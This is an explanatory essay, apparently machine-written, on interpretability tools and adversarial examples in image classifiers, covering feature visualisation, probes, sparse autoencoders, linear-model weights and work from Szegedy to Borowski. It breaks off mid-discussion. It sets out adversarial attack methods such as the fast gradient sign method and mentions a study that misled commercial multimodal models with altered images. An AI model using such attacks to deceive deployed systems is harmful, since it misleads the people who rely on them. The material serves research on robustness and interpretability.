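# Do interpretability tools show that deep networks behave as intended, given their vulnerability to adversarial examples?

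## What do the two fields study, and what would "behaving as intended" mean?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", through a series of simple arithmetic steps. If the series is long, the network is called deep. A training procedure automatically adjusts the numbers in that arithmetic over many examples until the outputs mostly match the labels that people gave. Deep networks often perform very well, but their makers can see every number inside them and still have little idea how they work.

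Interpretability researchers look for parts of a trained network that people can understand, and have found many. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) shows one component that responds to table lamps and another that responds to bicycle wheels. Researchers who study adversarial examples look for inputs that networks get wrong even though people can hardly see how those inputs differ from ordinary ones. They have also found many, and the problem remains open. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used decade-old attack techniques to mislead GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and other commercial models with subtly altered images.

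Whether the lamp detector is reassuring, given the altered images, depends on what "behaving as intended" means, and people use the phrase in at least three ways. This section defines some terms before explaining those meanings.

### Layers, units and directions

A digital image is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. A network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, using weights adjusted during training. It then applies a simple rule to each sum (commonly, replacing negative results with zero) and passes the new list to the next layer.

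A unit is one entry in a layer's output. Most image research uses convolutional networks, in which a layer slides the same small grid of weights over every part of the image. In these networks, "unit" usually means a whole channel, which is the map of responses that one grid produces across the image. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input.

A layer's activations on an input x form a vector, φ(x). A layer with three units might give (2, 0, 5) for some photograph. A direction is another vector of the same length, and reading the layer along a direction means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Along (0.6, 0, 0.8), the reading for the photograph is 1.2 + 4 = 5.2. Along (0, 0, 1), it is 5, the activation of the third unit. So every unit is a direction, but most directions are mixtures of units. Mixtures can also be meaningful. *Feature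 Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, adds a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit to get a direction for black-and-white mosaics. When researchers talk about a feature inside a network, they usually mean a property of the input that the network represents along some direction.

### The tools on each side

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2020), a survey of both fields, divides interpretability methods into feature-level and model-level. Feature-level methods score the parts of an input by how much they mattered for one output, while model-level methods examine what the components inside a network do. Under this division, attribution maps are feature-level, and feature visualisation, probes and sparse autoencoders are model-level.

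Feature visualisation means making an image that strongly activates a chosen unit or direction. The computer starts from random noise and changes the pixels in small steps to raise the activation. For one unit in GoogLeNet, an image classifier, this produced pictures of several kinds of ball.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on a layer's activations without changing the network. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once. For activations h, a linear probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where W and b are the probe's own weights and softmax turns scores into probabilities. To test whether a layer carries information about lions, researchers can record its activations for savannah photographs with and without a lion, then train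 a probe to tell the two sets apart. If the probe does well on new photographs, the layer carries that information in a form that a weighted sum can pick up.

An attribution map scores how much each part of one input contributed to one output. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the derivative of a network's score for a class with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. The size of the derivative is the pixel's value on the map. On a photograph of a dog, one would expect the bright area to fall roughly on the dog. They used such maps to locate objects in a 2013 contest, with a network trained only on labels, not outlines, and got 46.4% of test images wrong, compared with the winner's 29.9%.

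Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are more recent, and researchers apply them mostly to language models. An SAE is a second model that rewrites a layer's activations H as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the formula, here with σ for a simple nonlinear rule:

SAE(H) = W_dec σ(W_enc H + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ H

The inner part turns H into a much longer list, and training makes nearly all of its entries zero on any given input. The outer part rebuilds H by adding up one direction for each nonzero entry. Each entry gets a label summarising the inputs that activate it. One well-known entry responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The labels describe entries in the SAE, which only approximates the network.

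The other field centers on one object, the adversarial example, which is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model errs even though the correct answer stays the same. The standard illustration is a photograph of a panda that a classifier labels "gibbon" after a change that no person would notice. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines a perturbation δ of an image x with correct label y as successful if δ belongs to a set of allowed perturbations and the highest-scoring class for x + δ is not y.

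The perturbation budget, ε, fixes that set. In the max norm, it limits how far any single colour value may move. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images, so each value may shift by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. For the larger ImageNet photographs, it uses 4/255. In the L2 norm, the budget limits the overall length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. RobustBench's L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. An attacker could use all of it to move one colour value of one pixel by half its range, or to move all 3,072 values by about two steps each.

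The two fields' tools overlap. Simonyan and colleagues noted that the derivative behind an attribution map also identifies the pixels that need the least change to move the score the most. Liu and colleagues conclude that subtracting the attribution vector from the image can therefore serve as an attack.

### Szegedy et al., 2013

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) is an early paper that covers both interpretability and adversarial examples. Its experiments used several networks, including small ones for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the image classifier AlexNet. AlexNet had won the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with an error rate of 16.4% against 26.1% for the runner-up (*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, 2013).

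Researchers at the time often studied a unit by collecting the images that activated it most and looking for what they had in common. Szegedy and colleagues did this with held-out images, then repeated it with a random direction in place of the unit. The digits that most activated one unit shared a round lower stroke, and those that scored highest along one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, too, both kinds of collection looked equally coherent. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole, and that single units are no more meaningful than random directions.

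But they judged this by eye, and almost anyone will see a theme in a row of similar-looking digits. Bau and colleagues measured interpretability instead. They had images with pixel-by-pixel labels for more than a thousand visual concepts, and they called a unit a detector for a concept if the region where the unit was most active overlapped enough with the labelled region. Then they took a 256-unit layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes and rotated its activation space at random, so that each new "unit" was a random mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop for a second network as well. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than units do. So the original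 claim survives in a weaker form. Meaningful directions exist away from the units, but the units are still much more interpretable than random directions.

In the rotation experiment, the next layer can undo the rotation exactly, so the rotated network gives the same output as the original for every possible input. The two networks therefore have exactly the same adversarial examples, even though the rotation can remove four fifths of the concept detectors in a layer.

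The other half of the 2013 paper starts from an assumption that most people took for granted: if a network labels an image correctly, then every image close enough to it should get the same label. Szegedy and colleagues went looking for exceptions. Take an image x, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and pick any wrong label l. Then find the smallest change r that produces that label:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

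Here f is the classifier, ‖r‖₂ is the L2 length of the change, and m is the number of pixel values. The last condition keeps the result a valid image. The exact solution is impractical to compute for a deep network, so they minimised c|r| + loss(x + r, l) instead. The loss gets smaller as the network's output moves towards the label l, and c|r| penalises large changes. A search over the constant c finds a value at which the predicted label changes but r is still tiny. Since this is an approximation, the smallest change that works may be even smaller.

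The search worked on every image they tried, in every network they studied, including simple linear classifiers. In their examples, AlexNet labels randomly chosen photographs correctly before the change and labels them all "ostrich" after it. The average distortion over 64 such examples was 0.0065, or less than two steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Random noise is much less effective. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 left MNIST digits hardly readable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Perturbations found by the search, at about a sixteenth that size, reduced accuracy to zero.

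To test whether this was a quirk of one training run, the researchers split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves, trained networks on each half, and tried the perturbed digits from one network on the others. Perturbations just large enough to fool the original network made networks trained on the other half misclassify only 5% to 8% of digits, compared with 2% to 3% under random noise of similar size. When the perturbations were enlarged to a standard deviation of 0.1, the error rose to between 22% and 50%, while noise of that size still caused less than 3%. The enlarged perturbations transferred almost completely between two differently built networks trained on the same half. The common summary that "adversarial examples transfer" is therefore true of the enlarged perturbations in this experiment, but only weakly true of the minimal ones when the training data differ.

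Szegedy and colleagues only guessed at the cause. They suggested that adversarial examples may be so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet so densely spread that nearly every image has one close by, just as every number has fractions arbitrarily close to it.

### Three readings of "as intended"

In the weakest sense, a network behaves as intended if it is correct on ordinary inputs. To check this, researchers set aside a random part of the data before training and count the network's errors on it afterwards. AlexNet's 16.4% error rate was measured this way, and it would be the same however the network arrived at its answers.

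"Behaving as intended" may instead mean that the network is correct for the reasons people had in mind. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call this the intended solution and contrast it with shortcuts, rules that succeed on data like the training data and fail elsewhere. In their toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons using images where stars are always at the top right or bottom left and moons are in the other two corners. The network does well on new images with the same layout but is reduced to guessing when the shapes move, because it learned to classify them by position. No test set with the old layout could have revealed this, since classifying by shape or by position gives the same answers on it. They also describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from a number of hospitals largely by identifying the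 hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and using how common pneumonia was there. They concede that which reasons count as intended depends on who is judging, and for complex problems people mostly can't write the intended solution down.

Or the demand may be that the network is correct on every input within a budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this into a goal for training:

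minimise over θ the average, over the data, of max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, S is the set of allowed perturbations, and L is the loss, which measures how wrong the output is. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause on one image. If it is small enough, no allowed perturbation changes the label the network gives that image, a guarantee that counting errors cannot provide. This maximum is hard to compute. As Croce and colleagues explain, attacks only give an upper bound on robust accuracy, the share of inputs that stay correct under all allowed perturbations. A successful attack proves that the network is not robust on an image, but a stronger attack might succeed where another failed. Certification methods prove a lower bound, often a very pessimistic one.

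A classifier can satisfy one of these readings and fail another. Geirhos and colleagues mention classifiers that rely on grass to recognise cows. Such a classifier could in principle withstand every change within the 8/255 budget, because no change that small removes the grass from an image. It would still be using the wrong feature, and it would fail on a cow at the beach.

The evidence divides along the same lines. Held-out accuracy bears on ordinary inputs, while attacks and certificates bear on correctness within a perturbation budget. Attacks also bear on the network's reasons, though less directly, because Geirhos and colleagues take a successful attack as an indication that the network may be using something like a shortcut. Interpretability tools aim to reveal those reasons, but each gives only part of them. Feature visualisation gives an image that can drive a unit, and a probe establishes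 that a layer contains some information, but not that the network uses it. Neither covers the whole neighbourhood of an input. Szegedy and colleagues raised this problem with inspecting the images that most activate a unit, which gives insight into some of the data but leaves the network's behaviour elsewhere unexplained. Ladner and Althoff raise a similar problem with SAEs, which researchers usually check only on clean data. In Ladner and Althoff's tests, swapping a single word for a synonym could replace many of the most active features.

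Researchers find units and directions that match human concepts, which seems to be evidence that networks classify for roughly the reasons people had in mind. Yet networks of the same design change their answers under perturbations that, to a person, leave all of those reasons unchanged.

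## Why can a linear model be fooled when all its weights are visible?

Linear classifiers have adversarial examples too, even though they have no hidden layers. Szegedy and colleagues found them with the same search they ran on deep networks, whose many layers make their behaviour hard to follow. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and picks a label from the total, so anyone can print out the weights and check the sum.

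Szegedy and colleagues found that linear classifiers were about as easy to fool as deep ones. They trained several models on MNIST digits and measured the average distortion needed to reduce each model's accuracy on its training digits to zero. Distortion is the root-mean-square change per pixel, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Classifier | Error on ordinary test digits | Average distortion needed |
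|---|---|---|
| Linear, light weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 9.4% | 0.1 |
| Linear, heavy weight decay | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |

Heavy weight decay made the linear classifier more than twice as hard to fool, but it then got a fifth of ordinary digits wrong.

### How small changes add up

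Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain how a linear model can be fooled using little more than addition and multiplication. Digital images often store each colour value in 8 bits, which discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the full range. If the classes are well separated, a classifier should not respond to a change that small. Yet a linear classifier can respond strongly to it if the change affects every pixel at once.

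Call the weights w and the input x, so that the score is w·x. Add a perturbation η in which no entry is larger than ε. The new score is

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

To push the score up as far as possible, raise every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lower every pixel with a negative weight by ε. In symbols, η = ε·sign(w). Every pixel then pushes the score in the same direction and nothing cancels. If there are n inputs and the mean absolute weight is m, the shift is

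w·η = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

The max norm of this perturbation is ε however many inputs there are, while the shift in the score grows with n.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 colour values. Suppose that m = 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the value of ε that Goodfellow and colleagues used on GoogLeNet, where it corresponds to the smallest step of the 8-bit encoding. Each colour value then adds only 0.00007 to the score, but together they add 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. If the classifier turns scores into probabilities with the usual logistic curve, a shift of that size can raise a class's probability from under 1% to over 99%.

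Random noise shifts the score far less than the aligned perturbation does. If every weight has absolute value 0.01 and the sign of each change is random, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, and the typical net shift is εm√n, or about 0.03. The aligned perturbation shifts the score √n times as much, here nearly 400 times. This fits the earlier finding that noise does much less damage than a perturbation found by search.

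Goodfellow and colleagues call the effect "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message in something that looks ordinary, such as a picture. The perturbation is faint, but it lines up exactly with the weights, and a weighted sum responds to whatever lines up with its weights, even when other patterns in the image are much stronger.

### Handwritten 3s and 7s

The simplest test used logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns the score w·x + b into a probability using the logistic curve. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they shifted every pixel by ε = 0.25, in a direction depending on the sign of that pixel's weight.

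A change of 0.25 is large enough for anyone to see. It equals about 64 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, eight times the budget that RobustBench allows on CIFAR-10. Goodfellow and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that each MNIST pixel encodes little more than "ink" or "no ink", and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. So the experiment shows that a visible perturbation can change a classifier's answer without changing a person's.

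For a linear model, nobody needs to run an attack to find out how bad things can get. Write y = 1 for one digit and y = −1 for the other. If one ignores the limits on valid pixel values, the model stays correct under every perturbation within the budget exactly when

y(w·x + b) > ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

Dividing the left side by the sum of the absolute weights gives the smallest ε that brings this input to the boundary.

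Knowing the worst-case shift doesn't make it easy to reduce. Goodfellow and colleagues derive a formula for including it in the training loss, where it acts somewhat like a penalty on the size of the weights. But a linear score changes at the same rate everywhere, so it cannot stay constant around each training image and also give different answers for different images. A network with a hidden layer can in principle do both if the layer has enough units, but ordinary training isn't guaranteed to find such a solution.

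The constant rate of change also causes trouble far from the data. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to a linear classifier for all ten digits. It gave some digit a probability above one half for 59.8% of the images, and its average confidence on those was 70.8%. They also tried a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored centre, and it made no such mistakes. The RBF network was wrong on 55.4% of adversarial digits, but its average confidence on the mistakes was 1.2%, against 60.6% on clean digits. However, RBF units don't generalise very well, and the deeper versions the researchers tried were difficult to train.

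### From linear models to deep networks

A deep network isn't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that it is close enough. Designers choose components that behave in nearly linear ways because such networks are easier to train. The rule that replaces negative values with zero, for instance, leaves positive values alone. If a network behaves almost linearly around an image, an attacker can treat it as linear there and use the same trick, with the derivative of the loss in place of the weights:

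η = ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The symbol ∇ₓL stands for the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each pixel. In the fast gradient sign method, an attacker calculates these derivatives in a single backward pass through the network, keeps only their signs and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. This takes one step, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had to solve an optimisation problem for each image. The method finds the worst perturbation that changes no pixel by more than ε, exactly for logistic regression and approximately for a deep network.

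The approximation is accurate enough to produce effective attacks. A maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, gets about 1% of clean MNIST digits wrong. Under attack at ε = 0.25, it got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A convolutional maxout network for CIFAR-10 got 87.15% wrong at ε = 0.1, on rescaled pixel values.

The success of a crude linear attack is some evidence for the linear explanation, and Goodfellow and colleagues collected more. They changed an image of a digit step by step along the attack direction and plotted the network's scores for the ten classes. The lines were visibly made of straight pieces, and once the answer was wrong it stayed wrong over a wide range of ε. This suggests that adversarial examples fill whole regions of the space of images, so an attacker only needs to move in roughly the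 right direction. It counts against the guess that they are scattered through the space like fractions among the real numbers.

Adversarial examples don't seem to come from quirks of individual networks, because averaging many networks doesn't remove most of them. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks misclassified 91.1% of adversarial digits, and 87.9% when the attack targeted only one member. Training on random noise of the same size as the adversarial changes didn't help either. These networks misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of adversarial digits, depending on the kind of noise, as one would expect if random changes mostly cancel out.

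The evidence on whether deep networks resemble linear ones is more mixed. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when adversarial digits fooled both a maxout network and a linear classifier, the two gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. The maxout and RBF networks agreed 54.3% of the time. Some of this agreement may only reflect which digits look alike. In MNIST experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, minimal perturbations that reduced the lightly penalised linear classifier to zero accuracy fooled the two networks with hidden layers on only 2% and 3.9% of digits. The larger perturbations made for the heavily penalised classifier fooled them on 48.1% and 47%, while random noise of about twice that size fooled them on 5% or less. Deep networks are therefore sensitive to directions that matter to a linear classifier, but less sensitive than the linear classifier is.

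### Is linearity the cause?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the formula εmn gives the size of the shift but not the size of the original score, w·x. A shift of 10.5 is large if typical scores are near 5 but small if they are near 500. The score is also a sum over n inputs, so if an image gets larger while the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the score and the shift both grow in proportion to n, and the ratio between them stays the same.

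They checked this by enlarging the images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which gave their linear support vector machine over 50 times as many inputs. Its error rate was 2.7% at both sizes. The perturbations that made it misclassify 99% of digits had an L2 length of 4.6 for the small images and about 31 for the large ones. This is roughly 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the extra inputs did not make the classifier easier to fool.

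The comparison with random noise still holds despite this objection, because a change aligned with the weights shifts the output about √n times as much as one of the same size with random signs. The number of inputs, n, helps explain why an adversarial perturbation is so much more effective than noise of the same size, but not why a very small perturbation is enough to fool the model.

Tanay and Griffin also built a case in which a linear model has thousands of inputs and no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. The trained model gives weights near zero to the left half and equal weights to the right half. To reach the boundary, an attacker who follows the weights has to turn the whole right half grey, and a person would also call that image halfway between the classes.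 Going further produces an image that really belongs to the other class. They admit that the example is artificial, but it shows that linearity and many inputs don't produce adversarial examples by themselves.

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that the boundary between classes can tilt until it lies very close to the data. Suppose two classes sit near (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the second coordinate varies by only about 0.001. One classifier uses the sign of x₁, and another uses the sign of x₁ + 100x₂. On real data the extra term is only about 0.1, so the two classifiers give nearly the same answers and can't be distinguished on a test set. But the point (1, 0) has to move a distance of 1 to change its label under the first classifier and only 0.01 under the second, almost all of it in x₂. Tanay and Griffin work out a more extreme case, where the data's variance is a million times smaller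 in one direction than in the other. Turning the weight vector from 9 degrees to 81 degrees towards the low-variance direction changes the label of only 0.2% of the data.

The tilt of a trained boundary depends on regularisation, meaning penalties, such as weight decay, that discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely. Tanay and Griffin trained models on the 3s and 7s at seven levels of regularisation and compared each weight vector with the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. With the strongest regularisation, the angle between them was about 4 degrees, the weights looked like a blurry 3 with a 7 subtracted, and only a clearly visible change to an image fooled the model. With the weakest, the angle was about 83 degrees, the weights looked like random noise, and a barely perceptible change was enough. Test error on unaltered images was lowest at an intermediate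 level.

In the original experiment with logistic regression, Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that people would not readily recognise the perturbation as having anything to do with 3s and 7s. Tanay and Griffin think people can recognise it, since the weights behind it resemble the difference between an average 3 and an average 7. They attribute the experiment's 99% error rate to a mild form of the problem, unlike the form in which faint, noisy perturbations fool GoogLeNet. They hypothesise that overfitting causes a nonlinear kind of tilting in deep networks, but admit that they don't know how to regularise the networks to prevent it.

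One of their results supports inspecting the weights. They rescaled every pixel before training, a standard preparation step, and the test error improved to 1.2%. But a few pixels near the edge of the image now dominated the weights, and an attacker could change the label by altering pixels that don't touch the digit. The test error didn't reveal this, but a person who looked at a picture of the weights would have seen at once that something was wrong.

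Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linear explanation on deep networks. A network that uses only weighted sums and a rule that replaces negative values with zero is exactly linear within small regions of the input space, and its slope changes where one region meets the next. They wrote an algorithm that finds every crossing between regions along a straight line between two images. If the network were linear around an image, the line from that image to its adversarial version would stay within one region, but it crossed many. For normally trained networks, attack directions crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions as random directions over the same distance. The middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so for about a quarter of the images the attack direction crossed no more regions than the random one.

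Crossing many regions wouldn't matter if the slope barely changed between them. So Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the derivatives at the original image with those along the way, and found an average error of more than 250%. They conclude that the assumption behind the linear explanation is false.

That may be too strong, because the fast gradient sign method works as long as the chosen direction keeps increasing the loss, even if the individual derivatives change a great deal. The method's high success rate suggests that the direction often does. The measurements do rule out the literal picture of a network as one flat slope between an image and its adversarial version. They also make it hard to blame linearity as such, since networks trained to resist attacks crossed up to five times fewer regions than ordinary ones, which makes them more linear. The toy images with black and white halves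 also suggest that linearity alone isn't to blame, since a linear model is safe if a small change can't move its score very far relative to the distance between the classes.

### Weights can mislead on ordinary data

The weights of a linear model show how much the score changes when an input changes, which is what an attacker needs to know. People who interpret models often want to know where in the input the information about the class lies. Weights can be badly misleading about that, even when nobody has tampered with the data.

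Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain the problem for researchers who train classifiers on brain recordings. Suppose that there are two measurement channels. Channel 1 picks up the brain signal s that differs between two experimental conditions, plus a strong disturbance d, such as the heartbeat. Channel 2 picks up only the heartbeat:

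x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d

The best classifier subtracts channel 2 from channel 1, because x₁ − x₂ = s, so its weights are (1, −1). Someone who reads the size of a weight as a measure of relevance will conclude that both channels carry the brain signal equally, although channel 2 contains none of it. Channel 2 has a large weight because the classifier uses that channel to cancel the heartbeat. The two weights show only that at least one of the channels contains the signal.

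An input that looks useless on its own can even get the larger weight. In another example by Haufe and colleagues, two classes have different averages in channel 1 but the same average in channel 2, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. Channel 1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and channel 2 alone has 0.04. The best linear combination reaches 0.92 and gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. The sign of a weight is no more reliable than its size, since it may reflect the noise that the classifier needs to remove.

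Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who uses classifier weights to decide which brain tissue to spare. The surgeon could protect a region unrelated to the function in question and cut into one involved in it.

For linear models they give a correction. Instead of the weights, compute how strongly each input varies together with the classifier's output. With a single output, and up to a constant factor, this is

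a = Σₓw

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, a table of how each pair of inputs varies together. In the heartbeat example the output is s. If the heartbeat is independent of the brain signal, channel 1 varies with s and channel 2 doesn't, so a is proportional to (1, 0), which is the right answer. But Σₓ comes from the data and isn't among the model's parameters. A person who had every weight and no data could not make the correction.

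These examples show that large weights can mislead, but they don't show that large weights usually do. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the weights are proportional to a and one can read them directly. Haufe and colleagues say that inputs from brain recordings are hardly ever uncorrelated, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually correlated too. The same caution applies to the weights of a linear probe.

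The heartbeat classifier is also open to attack because it works only when both channels record the same heartbeat. If someone disturbs channel 2 alone, subtracting the channels no longer cancels the two heartbeat recordings, and the classifier's output changes as if the brain signal had changed.

### Are linear models more interpretable?

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that the common belief that linear models are interpretable mixes up several properties. One is whether a person can take in the whole model and work through its calculation in a reasonable time. This is possible with five weights but not with 150,528, so a small neural network may be easier to work through than a large linear model. Another is whether each part has an intuitive meaning. Linear models often need elaborate hand-made inputs to match the accuracy of deep networks, which usually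 work from raw data such as pixels, and a weight explains very little if nobody understands its input. Linear models do have a clear advantage in how they learn, because researchers can prove that training will reach a unique solution.

Even when every input has a plain name, its weight depends on what else is in the model. In Lipton's example, the association between flu risk and vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. If people at high risk get vaccinated more often, a model without those indicators may associate vaccination with more flu. A reader who sees that weight and takes it as advice will wrongly conclude that people should avoid vaccination.

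Lipton also describes a real linear model that people manipulate. The credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. One input is the debt ratio, which borrowers can improve by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before. This raises their score without changing their ability to repay. It is much like an adversarial example, since the input changes in a way that should not affect the answer, though the change need not be small or invisible.

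Linear models are interpretable in another sense. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) calls one class of models more interpretable than another if questions about its outputs take less computation to answer. Under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems whose answers are easy to check are hard to solve), it proves that linear models are strictly more interpretable than neural networks in this sense. One such question is how small a perturbation can change a label. Answering it takes one division for the digit classifier, but no known method is both exact and fast for deep networks in general.

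A person who can see every weight of a linear model can calculate its score on any input, the effect of any change to that input, and the worst change within a given size limit, without knowing what the weights mean. But the weights alone are not enough to tell which input features carry information about the class, because that also depends on how the features vary together in the data. The weights also don't show whether a changed label is a mistake, because that depends on what is in the altered image.

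## Does feature visualisation explain how a network handles ordinary images?

The weights of a linear image classifier form a picture. A unit deep inside a network has no such picture, because its response to one pixel depends on the other pixels. Feature visualisation, also called activation maximisation, provides an artificial image instead.

People who use feature visualisation usually want to know what a unit does when the network processes an ordinary photograph. Researchers have tested whether the artificial images it produces are a good guide to this, using experiments with people, measurements inside a network and a mathematical proof.

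### Making the pictures

Let s(x) be the activation of the chosen unit on an image x. The search starts from random noise and repeats one step hundreds or thousands of times:

x ← x + α∇ₓs(x)

Here ∇ₓs(x) is the list of derivatives of the activation with respect to each pixel, and α is a small step size.

The result depends on what s measures. *Feature Visualization* mostly uses the activation of a whole channel, but s can also be the activation at one position, the response of an entire layer or the score for a class such as "dog". For classes, raising the raw score produced better pictures than raising the probability. The usual explanation is that the easiest way to raise the probability of "dog" is often to lower the scores of all the other classes, which doesn't require anything that looks like a dog.

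A dataset already contains photographs that activate the unit. The article's main reason for searching for an image instead is that photographs mix the causes of an activation with things that merely accompany them. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, nearly all the photographs that activate it most will show whole dog faces, so nobody can tell from them which part matters. An image built up from noise should contain only what raises the activation.

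But the plain search produces noise full of fine repeating patterns instead of an eye or a face, and the unit responds strongly to this noise. If the search runs long enough, some of what the unit really detects tends to appear too, but the patterns still dominate the image.

### Why the plain search ends in noise

Feature visualisation is closely related to the fast gradient sign method, since both follow a derivative with respect to the pixels. But feature visualisation starts from noise instead of a photograph, raises an activation instead of the loss, and doesn't limit the size of the perturbation. Neither method favours images that look like real objects, so tiny changes can add up in feature visualisation just as they do in an attack. *Feature Visualization* places adversarial examples at the unconstrained end of a range of methods.

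Part of the pattern comes from the way networks shrink an image as they process it. Many layers move their grid of weights several pixels at a time, or keep only one value from each small block. Calculating derivatives backwards through such a layer gives some pixels larger values than their neighbours, which leaves a checkerboard. However, the article says that the causes of the patterns are not fully understood. The choice of distance measure also affects the noise. The steepest direction under the max norm, used by the fast gradient sign method, contains more fine-grained noise than the ordinary derivative.

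Researchers have to add constraints to get a legible picture, and each kind has a drawback. They can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at every step, but this also suppresses real edges. They can move the image during the search, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after a small shift survive. In the article, each of the 2,560 steps shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. Or they can restrict the search to images from a generator trained on real photographs. This gives the most realistic pictures, but it may be unclear which parts come from the unit and which from the generator.

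The search in the article adjusts waves of different frequencies instead of individual pixels, with the waves rescaled so that fine detail doesn't dominate. This doesn't change any image's activation, but it can change which image the search finds. The article leaves open whether the method only speeds up the search or also changes its result.

A formula makes it easier to see what the constraints contribute. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the constrained search as finding the image that maximises

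s(x) − λR(x)

where R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural and λ sets its strength. This is the same as finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(s(x)) · exp(−λR(x)). The second factor doesn't depend on the unit at all. It is an assumption about what images look like, and the person running the search chooses it. With λ = 0 the result is noise, and with a very large λ it would satisfy the penalty whatever the unit responds to. No measurement in *Feature Visualization* says how much of a given picture comes from each factor.

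The noise that the constraints remove may be an accurate picture of the unit rather than a technical fault. For a linear unit, the image of a fixed L2 length that produces the highest activation is proportional to the weights. The weights of Tanay and Griffin's least regularised digit classifier looked like random noise, so its correct visualisation would also look like noise, and a clean picture of a 3 would be wrong. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) raise the same possibility for deep networks in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, asking whether the features that a network is really sensitive to might be imperceptible, as adversarial examples could suggest.

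The constraints remove the kind of pattern that attacks exploit, so a constrained picture can't describe a unit's response to every possible input. It could still accurately describe how the unit responds to photographs, which rarely contain such patterns.

### Can people predict activations from the pictures?

If a picture explains a unit, a person who has seen the picture should be able to predict how the unit will respond to a new image. Borowski and colleagues tested this on Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet). Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it very little, along with two new photographs, one from each extreme of the unit's range. They had to pick the new photograph that activates the unit more. In some trials the eighteen reference images were synthetic, made with the method from *Feature Visualization*. In others they were photographs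 from ImageNet, which the researchers had intended as a simple baseline.

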